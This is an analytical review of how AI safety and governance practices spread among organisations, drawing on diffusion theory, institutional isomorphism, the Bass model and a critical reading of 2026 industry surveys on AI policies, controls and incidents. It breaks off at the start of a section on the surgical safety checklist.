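# How AI Safety Practices Spread Among Organisations

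## How practices spread between organisations, and what counts as adoption

AI safety practices are repeated activities meant to prevent or limit harm from the AI systems an organisation builds or uses. Examples include testing a system before launch, filtering its answers, monitoring it in use, auditing its decisions for differences between men and women, and having a person review its recommendations. Organisations take up these practices at very different rates. A large bank may have a department that re-examines every model before anyone relies on it, while a ten-person firm may paste client files into a chatbot and have no rule about doing so.

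Research on this subject borrows from the older study of how innovations spread, which began with farmers taking up fertilisers and new seeds and later turned to doctors, firms and governments. Four explanations for adoption come up repeatedly: a law or a supervisor requires the practice, other organisations already have it, something has gone wrong, or a supplier has built it into a product. Researchers can seldom separate these cleanly with the data they have. Another difficulty is that "adopted" can describe anything from a sentence in a policy document to a routine that staff carry out every day.

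### Terms

A developer trains an AI model, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers. If an insurance company buys access to a language model and puts it on its website to answer questions about claims, the insurer is the deployer and the company that trained the model is the developer. Some organisations are both. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models and runs them in its own products.

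A guardrail is a control that checks or limits what the system receives, outputs or does while it is running. The insurer's might be a filter that removes bank account numbers from an answer before it reaches the screen. An evaluation is a structured test of the system's abilities, errors or risks. For example, before launch, staff put 300 old customer questions to the chatbot and count the answers that contradict the policy wording. An incident is an event in which the system caused harm or nearly did, such as when the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the policy covers flood damage and the customer pays a builder before learning that it doesn't. The same event at a rival insurer also counts as an incident, since organisations react to each other's accidents as well as their own.

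### Rogers and the attributes of an innovation

The standard account of diffusion comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* appeared in 1962. *Institutional Theory (IT) and Diffusion of Innovation (DOI)* (Reis and Pinheiro, 2025) recounts how Rogers treated diffusion as communication, in which word of an innovation passes through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. Rogers sorted the members by how early they adopt, into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. The share that has adopted typically follows an S-shaped curve over time. Few adopt at first because there are few adopters to learn from. Growth then speeds up as those who haven't adopted meet more people who have, and it slows when hardly anyone is left to adopt.

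How fast an innovation spreads depends on how potential adopters see it. Rogers listed five attributes, which DePaul University's *Attributes of Innovations* briefly defines. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation is than what it replaces, in cost, function or image. Compatibility is how well it fits existing values, skills and work practices. Complexity is how hard it is to understand and use, and is the only one of the five that slows adoption. Trialability is whether people can try it without much effort or expense, and observability is how easily others can see the results.

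The antibiotic tetracycline, which the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953, did well on every count. According to *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001), it was chemically close to two antibiotics that doctors already used, and doctors were keen on antibiotics in general. A doctor could try it on one patient with an acute infection and soon know whether it had worked. It had fewer side effects than its three rivals and cost the same.

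The benefit of a safety practice is that a harmful event does not happen. Rogers called such practices preventive innovations, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast them with products that bring instant satisfaction, because the reward of prevention comes late or never. Suppose that a deployer runs a 2% risk of a serious data leak each year and that a filter cuts this to 1%. The deployer pays for the filter now, and in 98 years out of 100 it would have had no leak anyway. Detecting the difference at the usual statistical thresholds would require following roughly 2,300 firms with the filter and 2,300 without it for a year, so no single firm can learn from its own experience that the filter works. Part of the benefit also goes to outsiders, such as customers whose records stay private, which lowers the relative advantage as the buyer sees it.

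Safety practices differ more on the remaining attributes. A deployer can switch a filter on for one product and off again later. An evaluation programme needs staff who can write tests and a manager willing to delay a launch over the results. We would therefore expect filters to spread well ahead of evaluations on Rogers's criteria, regardless of which prevents more harm.

### Pressures on organisations

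In Rogers's account, adopters weigh up an innovation and decide whether to take it up. Another tradition starts from the observation that organisations often adopt a structure because it makes them look like proper organisations. Its central text, DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (1983), asks why organisations in the same field become so alike. It calls this process isomorphism and names three pressures behind it.

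Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, above all the state. Its plainest form is a mandate, a legal or supervisory requirement to adopt a practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, also count a customer that buys only from certified suppliers as a source of coercive pressure. This matters for AI because a hospital that refuses to buy software without a test report can lead a vendor to test its product even if no regulator has contacted the vendor.

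Mimetic pressure arises from uncertainty. When managers cannot tell which course is right, they copy organisations that seem successful or influential, which is what imitation means here. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, adopt an existing division of imitation into three kinds: copying large or successful organisations, copying what many others do, and copying what appears to have worked for others. The last kind is hardly possible in AI safety, because outsiders cannot see whether a practice worked. A deployer can see that a well-known bank has an AI ethics board, or that most of its own competitors have one, but not whether the boards prevented anything.

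Normative pressure comes from professions. People with the same training bring the same idea of good work to each new employer, and professional associations speed this up. A statistician who learned that nobody should approve their own model will expect an independent check at a new employer, whether or not a rule requires one.

These pressures are only weakly correlated with similarity among organisations. Heugens and Lander pooled 234 effect sizes from 51 studies and found average corrected correlations of 0.07 for coercive pressure, 0.09 for mimetic and 0.10 for normative. All three differ statistically from zero, but a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only one per cent of the variance. Only the mimetic effect was reliably positive across the range of studies, and it came mostly from organisations copying what many others did. Conformity also correlated with performance, at 0.23, though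 more with symbolic benefits such as reputation than with substantive ones such as lower costs. I would not rely heavily on the exact figures, because researchers have never agreed on what "similar" means. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe work on public organisations in the United Kingdom that found a high degree of conformity when it measured compliance with outside pressure, and much less when it measured convergence on a common practice.

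Incidents are one of two further routes that need adding for AI. Van den Bulte and Lilien recount an early example from the antibiotic market. In the summer of 1952 the American press picked up reports of dangerous side effects from Chloromycetin, a rival of the later tetracycline. The drug's share of the broad-spectrum market fell from 38% to 5% in four months. A warning from the American Medical Association in July also contributed to the fall, as did the federal drug regulator's decision to withdraw the drug's certificate until mid-August. But the scare outlasted the ban. More than a year later, with the drug long back on sale, its share was still only 10%. The scare also made doctors pay more attention to side effects, which were still a concern when tetracycline arrived with fewer of them.

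The other route is the vendor default, a practice that a supplier builds into a product and leaves switched on unless the buyer changes it. In DiMaggio and Powell's scheme, an organisation always responds to somebody outside it. Endacott and Leonardi argue in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism* that AI tools can also make organisations alike from within. A scheduling assistant that learns from all its users arranges meetings to suit the average user, and every firm that buys it drifts towards that pattern, often without noticing. Their argument concerns tools that learn from pooled data, such as meeting schedulers and predictive text. A safety filter that ships switched on is simpler, but it shares the feature that matters most for diffusion, which is that thousands of deployers can acquire the practice on the same day without having to decide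 anything.

### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass put outside pressure and imitation into one equation in 1969. Let F be the share of organisations that has adopted. Then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The factor 1 − F is the share of organisations that have not yet adopted the practice, and p + qF is the rate at which they adopt it. The term p represents outside pressure and is constant, while qF represents imitation and grows with the number of adopters. At the start F is zero, so the rate is just p. A practice that spreads only by imitation (p = 0) therefore never begins to spread unless some organisation adopts it for another reason.

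When p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 per year, adoption spreads mainly by imitation. Growth is fastest where the derivative of the equation's right-hand side with respect to F is zero, which is at F = (q − p)/(2q) = 0.38/0.8, or 47.5%. Solving the equation for time shows that adoption reaches this level ln(q/p)/(p + q) = ln(20)/0.42, or about 7.1 years, after the start. Without imitation (q = 0) and with p = 0.2, the equation reduces to F = 1 − e^(−0.2t), which gives 45% after three years.

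| Years since start | Mostly imitation (p = 0.02, q = 0.4) | Outside pressure only (p = 0.2, q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 3 | 11% | 45% |
| 5 | 25% | 63% |
| 7 | 46% | 75% |
| 10 | 76% | 86% |
| 15 | 96% | 95% |

After fifteen years the two populations look the same, but adoption among the imitators follows an S-curve, while adoption under outside pressure alone is fastest on the first day and slows from then on. *Modeling diffusion of multiple innovations via multilevel diffusion curves*, by the sociologist Gabriel Rossman and colleagues, treats an S-curve as a sign that a practice spread from within a population and a curve that flattens from the start as a sign of outside influence, and applies the idea to bribery in pop radio. Adoption under a law with a fixed deadline fits neither curve well, because most organisations have little reason to comply early and adoption probably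 jumps near the date.

### Imitation or a shared cause

It is risky to infer the cause of adoption from an S-shaped curve, because the same shape can appear when nobody imitates anybody. Van den Bulte and Lilien describe a product whose price falls by the same amount each year, and buyers whose maximum prices follow a bell curve. Few people buy at first, then many, then few again, which produces an S-curve without any contact between buyers. Much the same would happen with an AI evaluation tool whose price fell steadily. Van den Bulte and Lilien also quote Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, responding to the rain and not to each other.

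The best-known study that possibly made the mistake concerned the antibiotic tetracycline. In the 1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel traced the drug's spread among 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities. They asked the doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice and discussion, and checked prescription records for when each doctor began prescribing it. Their book *Medical Innovation* (1966) became standard evidence for social contagion, the idea that one person's adoption raises the chance that their contacts will adopt.

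Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the data with a variable that nobody had included, Lederle's marketing. The company had budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the drug's first year, about two a week, on top of journal advertisements and visits from salesmen. They counted advertising pages in three widely read medical magazines and used the counts to calculate a running total of marketing, which they reduced by a quarter each month. They then estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet adopted the drug would do so in a given month, based on the doctor's personal characteristics, the marketing total and earlier adoptions by the doctor's contacts.

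They used four measures of exposure to colleagues. Two were based on direct ties, and two on doctors who occupied the same position in the network and might compete for status. Without the marketing variables, contagion was significant in all four models, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with maximum exposure as for one with none. When the marketing variables were added, contagion was no longer significant in any of the models. A model with marketing but no contagion fitted about as well as the models with both.

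This is strong evidence that the original finding was unreliable, but weaker evidence that doctors did not influence each other. Lederle's marketing stock was the same for every doctor in a given month, so it would pick up the effects of anything else that rose over the same period, and its correlation with the exposure measures ranged from 0.68 to 0.80. The doctors' own accounts give some support to both marketing and colleagues' influence. Asked where they first heard of the drug, 52% named salesmen and 10% colleagues; for the last source before they adopted, 5% named salesmen and 28% colleagues, more than any other source. A later multilevel analysis of the same doctors found a network effect and described the marketing result as misleading. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* reports that marketing and contagion both affected adoption among physicians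 in Manhattan, and that the effect of contagion persisted after controls for salespeople, local markets and time. It estimates the social multiplier of marketing, the additional effect through contagion, at about 11%.

Much the same lesson applies to AI. Suppose half the firms in an industry begin filtering chatbot answers within a year. They may have copied each other, they may all have read about the same leak, or a cloud provider may have switched the filter on for all of them. A survey that records only which firms have a filter and when they got it cannot distinguish these explanations. Differences in exposure can help, such as a law that applies to firms in one city but not the next, or a default that one supplier introduced and its competitor did not.

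### Adoption, fidelity and decoupling

So far "adopted" has been a yes-or-no label. This does little harm for a drug, because prescribing it is the practice, but for a safety practice it leaves out most of what one would want to know. Implementation science, which developed in response to proven treatments failing to reach patients, makes finer distinctions. In 2011 Enola Proctor and colleagues proposed eight outcomes for judging an implementation, four of which apply directly to AI. Adoption is the decision to take up the practice, fidelity is how closely people carry it out as intended, penetration is how far it reaches within the organisation, and sustainment is whether it lasts.

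The insurer has adopted a practice if its board decides that a human must review every claim that the AI system proposes to reject. Fidelity is low if the reviewers click "confirm" without opening the file, much as a surgical team can tick a checklist that nobody has read aloud. Penetration is low if the rule covers home insurance but the motor department doesn't know about it. Sustainment fails if the reviews stop when the manager who championed them leaves. These losses multiply. If 80% of firms adopt a practice, apply it to half of their AI systems and carry it out properly on 60% of those, it is working as intended on 24% of systems, assuming that firms run similar numbers of them, though a survey of adoption would report 80%. Proctor's group also separated all eight outcomes from the effect on patients, because a clinic can deliver a treatment faithfully without it helping them.

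Organisational sociologists arrived at a similar distinction. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations under pressure to adopt a structure that does not suit their work will often adopt it formally and carry on as before, which they called decoupling. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a radical reform at Swedish Rail that management had expected to end in near chaos. The company formally adopted the reform, but rail traffic barely changed and its supervisors hardly noticed. Decoupling depends on outsiders believing that the organisation does what it says, which gives the organisation a reason to avoid close inspection.

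*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) widened the concept of decoupling, and *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Horneber, 2025) applies the wider version to AI. Horneber reviewed the research on why so many organisations struggle to put responsible AI into effect and found two gaps. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not implement it. In means-ends decoupling, it implements the policy, but the policy does not achieve its goal. For example, an insurer may require staff to review its AI system's rejections. If the reviewers never open the files, that is policy-practice decoupling. If they read every file carefully but cannot tell a wrong rejection from a right one because the system gives them no reasons, that is means-ends decoupling. Horneber also sees a large role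 for the practitioners who do the work, since they can push implementation forward or hold it back.

It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether an organisation failed to test a system against its principles or used tests that missed the problems. In October 2023 New York City published an AI action plan with principles of accountability, fairness and transparency, and created an official post to oversee them. By early 2024, a chatbot meant to explain regulations to small business owners was prone to giving them misleading advice, according to *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Perhaps nobody tested the chatbot against the principles, or perhaps the tests missed the errors. The first problem would call for more enforcement, and the second for better tests.

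How a practice reaches an organisation seems to affect how faithfully the organisation carries it out. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report research on long-term pay plans for chief executives in which firms that adopted late, in response to outside pressure, were less likely to implement the plans than early adopters were. They also cite evidence that strong coercive pressure makes decoupling (adopting a practice formally without carrying it out) more likely, especially where the organisation distrusts whoever applies the pressure. Other studies in the same review suggest that outside pressure can change what firms do. Employment equity laws in the United States changed firms' structures and later their practices, although the firms had a large say in what compliance meant. Companies were also more reluctant to decouple where a close relationship with the government made monitoring likely, and financial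 executives were less likely to leave an ethics code out of strategic decisions when customers, suppliers or shareholders pressed them. Whether outside pressure leads firms to carry out a practice seems to depend largely on whether anyone checks.

Work on voluntary sustainability standards describes a trade-off: rules that are concrete and uniform enough for an inspector to verify may be too rigid for the varied situations in which they have to work. For example, a regulator can require every deployer to run the same 200 test questions and confirm that each has done so. Fidelity will be high, but questions that suit a bank's chatbot may miss the errors a hospital's chatbot makes, and the hospital will still pass the check.

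## What surveys and interviews say about companies' AI governance

Most published figures on companies' AI governance come from surveys by consulting firms and professional associations. One person usually answers for a whole company, and nobody checks the answers against what the company does, so the results are better evidence of whether companies have adopted a practice than of how faithfully they follow it. Interview studies reach fewer companies but can show how staff do the work and what prompted it.

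### The main surveys of 2026

The consulting firm McKinsey ran two large surveys. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed people with direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a general survey of AI use, which included only a few questions about risk. Its respondents ranged from chief executives to individual employees. Deloitte's *State of AI 2026* (2026) is also a general survey, of business leaders.

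On 15 September, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) announced the results of its poll of senior AI decision-makers at large listed companies in the United States. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarises the main figures. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the same poll and a larger one that EY and the research firm Oxford Economics ran among business and government leaders. ISACA (2026), a professional association whose members include IT auditors and security staff, released European results from its yearly poll.

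| Survey | Who answered | Date | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, AI trust | About 500 organisations | December 2025 to January 2026 | Average score of 2.3 out of 4, up from 2.0 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries | 4 May to 8 June 2026 | Companies that profit most from AI try to mitigate more of its risks |
| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders | Published 2026 | 21% have mature governance of AI agents |
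| EY, United States (Neely) | 202 senior decision-makers | Published September 2026 | 98% have a formal AI governance policy |
| EY and Oxford Economics (EconoTimes) | 1,754 senior leaders | Reported December 2026 | 6% have full controls over most or all agents |
| ISACA, Europe | 681 professionals | 6 to 22 February 2026 | 59% do not know how fast they could halt an AI system |

McKinsey's score covers responsible AI, the industry's term for practices meant to keep AI safe, fair and private. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains that a company at level 1 has developed basic practices, one at level 2 is building them into its work, one at level 3 has all the necessary practices in place, and one at level 4 has a comprehensive programme fully running. The average company is still at level 2. Only about a third of organisations reached level 3 in strategy, in governance or in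 their control of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves, such as finding a supplier and placing an order.

The AI Index, an annual report from the Stanford University institute HAI, takes the company figures in its chapter on responsible AI from the same survey, which Stanford conducted with McKinsey. Those figures therefore do not independently confirm these results. McKinsey dates the two scores 2025 and 2026, whereas HAI labels the two survey rounds 2024 and 2025, so a reader comparing the publications could easily mistake two surveys for three years of progress.

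McKinsey, Deloitte and EY sell advice on AI governance, and ISACA sells training and credentials, so all four have a commercial reason to look for shortcomings. EY announced an "AI governance gap" in the headline for its September poll, and ISACA's strategy chief concluded from the European results that closing the gap would take skilled professionals. Respondents have the opposite incentive, because many are reporting on their own work. Executives have little reason to invent failings, so the true share who cannot detect unauthorised agents may well be higher than the quarter who admit it. Claims to have a policy deserve less trust, although respondents can at least look up whether one exists.

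Who chooses to respond also affects the results. A random sample of 202 companies would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, but that margin does not account for companies that ignored the invitation. McKinsey weighted its general survey by each country's share of world output, which corrects for a surplus of answers from one country but does not help if companies that take AI seriously are more willing to answer. A statistics office largely avoids this problem when it picks firms at random from a business register and requires them to reply.

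### Policies on paper and controls in use

In EY's American poll of 202 people, 98% of respondents had a formal AI governance policy, while 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. About four companies lacked a policy and about 53 could not detect such agents, so at least 49 or so, or 24% of the sample, had a policy but could not detect unauthorised agents. If their policies require approval for agents, these companies cannot know whether staff follow that rule, and decoupling could go unnoticed.

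Policies can be nearly universal while controls are rare, partly because a policy takes much less work. A board can approve one document for the whole company in an afternoon. Detecting unauthorised agents requires a list of approved ones, software to monitor for others, and someone to act on the alerts. The company also has to keep these up to date as departments buy new tools. In a separate poll of technology leaders, EY (2026) reports that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight, which could be true even if every company had a rule requiring approval.

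Companies may also suspend a rule when it gets in the way. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of decision-makers in EY's September poll knew their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. In Neely's account this had happened "at some point", so a company that skipped one review counts the same as one that skips them all. The poll also provides some evidence that reviews have an effect. Neely reports that 92% of organisations that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells such reviews, and the figure does not show how serious the problems were.

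The figures for controls are low partly because the researchers set strict criteria. To count among the 6% in the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, an organisation needed monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of its agents. If 40% of organisations had each capability, independently of the others, only about 6% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) would have all three. In the same survey, 52% said they used real-time oversight for most or all agents, so many of the other 94% reported at least one control.

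### How the wording changes the answer

Estimates of how many companies have an AI policy differ widely. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports 38%, while EY reports 98%. ISACA counted only formal, comprehensive policies, and its respondents worked in auditing, security, privacy and related jobs around the world. EY counted any formal policy, at large American companies. A company with only a two-page policy on chatbots could therefore count towards EY's 98% but not ISACA's 38%.

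The surveys also disagree about whether companies could stop a system that was going wrong. ISACA asked its European respondents how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. Of these, 59% did not know and 21% said within half an hour. ISACA took this to suggest that at most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for longer than that. This does not follow, because only 41% gave an answer other than "don't know", and about half of those said half an hour or less. The 59% may include organisations with a good shutdown procedure that the privacy officer answering the survey had never seen. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) gives similar worldwide results, in which 56% did not know and 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour.

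In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, by contrast, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. Revoking one agent's access is easier than halting a whole system, which explains some of the difference. The respondents were also senior leaders, who may be overconfident. When EY (2025) asked top executives to pick the right controls for five AI risks, on average only 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. A tested procedure is better evidence than either kind of estimate. According to ISACA (2026), only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

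The surveys differ most on how many organisations have had AI incidents. McKinsey found that 8% had experienced one. In EY's American poll, 36% had suffered one with material negative effects, and in EY's survey with Oxford Economics, 99% reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year. When the AI Index presents McKinsey's results, it defines an incident as one that caused actual harm, such as injury, a breach of rights or damage to property. The 99% includes anything that needed intervention or repair, however minor, so an agent booking the wrong meeting room would probably count if a colleague had to correct it. Definitions don't explain the whole gap, because the American poll's requirement of material effects also sounds strict, yet its figure is more than four times McKinsey's. That poll covered only large companies, nearly all of which used agents, so they may have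 had more chances for something to go wrong.

Results can also change as others repeat them. The accounting firm Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders in early 2026. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* (2026) reports that 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports the same finding as nearly 8 in 10 executives saying that their company couldn't pass. A manager who thought the company would very likely pass, but was not certain, would count towards the 78% but would disagree that the company couldn't pass.

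The AI Index contains a similar error. Its summary states that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025. The chapter shows that the share of organisations giving such roles primary responsibility for AI governance rose three percentage points, from 14% to 17%. These shares do not measure how many people hold such roles.

### Combining figures and reading trends

Multiplying ISACA's 38% with a comprehensive policy by the 6% with full controls over their agents does not give a reliable estimate of how many companies have both. The two figures describe different populations, and the product, 2%, also assumes that companies with a comprehensive policy are no more likely than others to have full controls. They probably are more likely. If every company with full controls also had such a policy, the share with both would be 6%.

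Two survey percentages can be multiplied when the second describes a subgroup of the first sample. In its 2025 release, EY reported that two-thirds of surveyed companies let employees develop or deploy AI agents on their own in some form, and that 60% of those companies had formal, organisation-wide policies governing this. So about 40% of all the companies surveyed allowed the activity and had such policies, while about 27% allowed it without them.

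ISACA's 38% in the spring and EY's 98% in September don't show a rush to write policies, because the two surveys asked different people about different things. ISACA's own increase, from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, is a fairer comparison, since the same association polled the same professions. But if a larger share of the second group came from big companies, the figure could rise without any company having changed. Size makes a large difference to how companies use AI, at least. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more were scaling up AI agents, against 22% at smaller ones.

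The rise in McKinsey's score from 2.0 to 2.3 is open to the same doubt. The earlier round, described in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, sampled more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, while the later round covered about 500 organisations. McKinsey also added a fifth dimension, the control of agents, to the four it had assessed before. But the score rose in all four regions that the AI Index lists, by between 0.1 points in North America and 0.4 in Latin America, so a change in the mix of regions cannot explain the rise. Some real improvement seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

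The AI Index also reports that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year. These figures come from a question about the effects of such policies, and one of the possible answers was "have not implemented RAI policies". A respondent whose company had an unused draft might have ticked "no significant impact" instead. A direct question about whether a policy existed, and since when, could have given different figures.

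Small subgroups make some changes look larger than they are. According to the AI Index, the share of organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50% among those that reported any. But only 8% of organisations reported incidents, roughly 60 respondents in the first round and 40 in the second, so the number with three to five rose from about 18 to about 20.

In McKinsey's 2025 general survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The best way to measure change is to ask the same people twice, and Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years. If plans for safety practices are no more reliable than plans for staffing, it means little that fewer than 2% of the 975 top executives in another survey, by EY (2025), had no plans to implement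 the responsible AI measures it asked about.

### What respondents name as the cause

In its survey on AI trust, McKinsey asked companies what had influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and the AI Index reports the answers. The most common was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, at 60%, followed by the EU AI Act at 43%. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, was at 36%, and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, was at 33%. Only 12% said that nothing on the list had influenced them.

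These answers show that governance staff at most companies have regulation in mind. They cannot show that regulation matters more than imitation or incidents, because the list contained only laws, standards and official principles. A manager who set up an AI review board because a competitor had one could not say so. The list also mixes legal requirements with voluntary documents. No law generally requires companies to follow the NIST framework, for example, and some that do may be copying respected firms or satisfying a customer.

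Changes in the answers are hard to interpret. The share reporting no influence fell from 17% to 12%, but McKinsey had added the ISO standard and the NIST framework to the list in the meantime, so some people who would earlier have ticked "none" could now choose one of those. McKinsey points to the declining influence of some regulations and suggests that companies are moving from compliance towards business value as a motive. The share citing the GDPR fell from 65% to 60%, but the share citing the EU AI Act rose from 41% to 43%. The answers are also a poor guide to which rules were in force. The share citing the American presidential order on AI rose from 19% to 21%, even though the government had revoked the Biden-era order in early 2025. Some respondents may have been thinking of a later order, or of habits that outlasted the old one.

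McKinsey also asked respondents what held them back. Gaps in knowledge and training were the most common answer, at 59%, followed by budgets at 48% and uncertainty about regulation at 41%. Only 14% named a lack of support from executives, but many respondents were themselves responsible for governance or investment, so they had reason not to blame leadership.

AI governance can seem a burden to those who go through it. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) describes a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, in which 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one initiative. It also covers an IBM survey in which 77% of technology executives said AI adoption was outpacing governance. Both can be true, because a company can delay the projects it reviews while others start without review.

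### What interview studies add

Interviewers can ask how a practice began, a question few of the surveys include. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. The review mostly covers people who build AI systems, so it is more informative about developers, and deployers with their own technical teams, than about firms that buy a chatbot.

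Fairness testing, including bias audits, has the clearest history. In the early studies, many practitioners had never done any. Developers who did test usually started after a public incident or because one employee cared about the issue. One organisation told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than search for harmful biases. Other developers found biases by accident or raised them in informal conversations.

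Studies published after 2023 describe more regular practices. Specialists had built dedicated testing pipelines, some developers called fairness testing habitual, and teams increasingly looked for bias while still deciding what a system should do. Documentation also became more regular, and for some staff it became part of how their employer measured their performance. This suggests that incidents prompt the first tests and formal roles then keep the testing going. That would help explain why a survey of current motives finds so little sign of incidents, since the manager who now runs the tests may have joined long after the incident that prompted them.

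Some of the change may come from who took part in the studies. Once companies create jobs in responsible AI, researchers can interview the people who hold them, and they naturally describe established routines. The strongest evidence on changing attitudes comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But this was a change in awareness, and Deng and colleagues stress that being aware of AI ethics often does not lead people to learn about it or prioritise it in their daily work.

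Interviewees also mentioned regulation, and comparing countries makes its role easier to see. Practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI and often attributed this to EU rules, above all the GDPR. In the United States and Britain, people more often first learned about it through company policies and public debate. Australians cited their government's ethics principles, which suggests that even official guidance can draw attention to the subject. But these countries differ in more than law, and participants in one German study also pointed to the country's tradition of worker councils, which long predates the GDPR.

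A law can give staff who already want to do this work an argument for asking managers for time and money, and they may be able to use it before the law takes effect. Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use the prospect of regulation to encourage companies to build capacity. Yet legal pressure did not reliably produce careful testing. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, studies found that organisations formally required fairness testing but seldom provided systematic support or people with the right expertise, and the testing stayed improvised.

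According to Deng and colleagues, a 2024 survey of large firms by Bughin also found that respondents broadly agreed their companies had responsible AI policies and guidelines, and widely acknowledged that putting them into effect was difficult. Bughin read the result as progress on earlier studies, in which practitioners had not known the basic concepts. That may be right, but the studies used different samples, a limitation shared by many of the trends reported in this field.

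### How far the data can show cause

A regression on 162 German companies comes closer to testing the explanations against each other. It related companies' compliance efforts to the kinds of pressure they faced. Imitation was associated with these efforts, but "coercive" pressure, which in this study meant pressure from customers, was not. The regression did not test the effect of the legal mandate, so the result is not evidence that laws don't work. The study also concerned digital compliance in general, of which AI is only a part.

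Even for customers, the finding is only weak evidence of no effect. Heugens and Lander's pooled correlation for coercive pressure was only 0.07, and an effect that small would reach statistical significance in about one in seven samples of 162 companies. The positive result for imitation may reflect a shared cause, such as common risks or advisers, rather than companies copying each other.

The consulting firms' surveys report many associations between governance and good results, with similar problems. McKinsey found that organisations that gave clear ownership of responsible AI to a dedicated role or an audit and ethics team scored 2.6 on average, against 1.8 where no function was clearly accountable. Appointing an owner may improve governance, but a company that already takes governance seriously is also more likely to appoint one. The score may also partly measure such appointments. EY's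 2025 survey of 975 executives linked real-time monitoring to a 65% greater likelihood of improved cost savings. Profitable companies can more easily afford monitoring, and an executive who is pleased with the company's AI may answer both questions favourably.

Deloitte's results are also open to more than one interpretation. According to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* (2026), companies with stronger outcomes were scaling up gradually while building governance. The governance could have improved the outcomes, or careful management could have produced both.

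Controls may also change how much risk a company takes. In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, among organisations that had seen an agent act incorrectly, 77% of those with full controls had stopped every incorrect action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. But 54% of those with full controls were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the rest. Better controls could make managers more willing to delegate, or managers who already planned to delegate could have adopted the controls first. A company that uses its controls to hand over riskier tasks may not be safer overall, even if it stops a larger share of errors.

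Controlled experiments could settle some of these questions, but only two of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review included them. Following the same companies over time would also help, since it would show whether an incident came before or after a new practice, but it would require many companies. If McKinsey's 552 repeat respondents each came from a different company, and 8% of those companies had an incident between two rounds, there would be 44 companies to compare with 508 others. If about half of the companies without an incident took up a practice, incidents would have to change that share by at least about 22 percentage points for the comparison to detect the effect reliably.

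## Surgical checklists, workplace inspections and airline accidents

Researchers studying older safety practices have had better evidence than company surveys. Hospitals record deaths after surgery, insurers record injured workers' claims, and regulators have occasionally applied a rule to some organisations but not to similar ones.

### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff check the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name, make sure the patient has had antibiotics within the last hour, and count the sponges and needles at the end.

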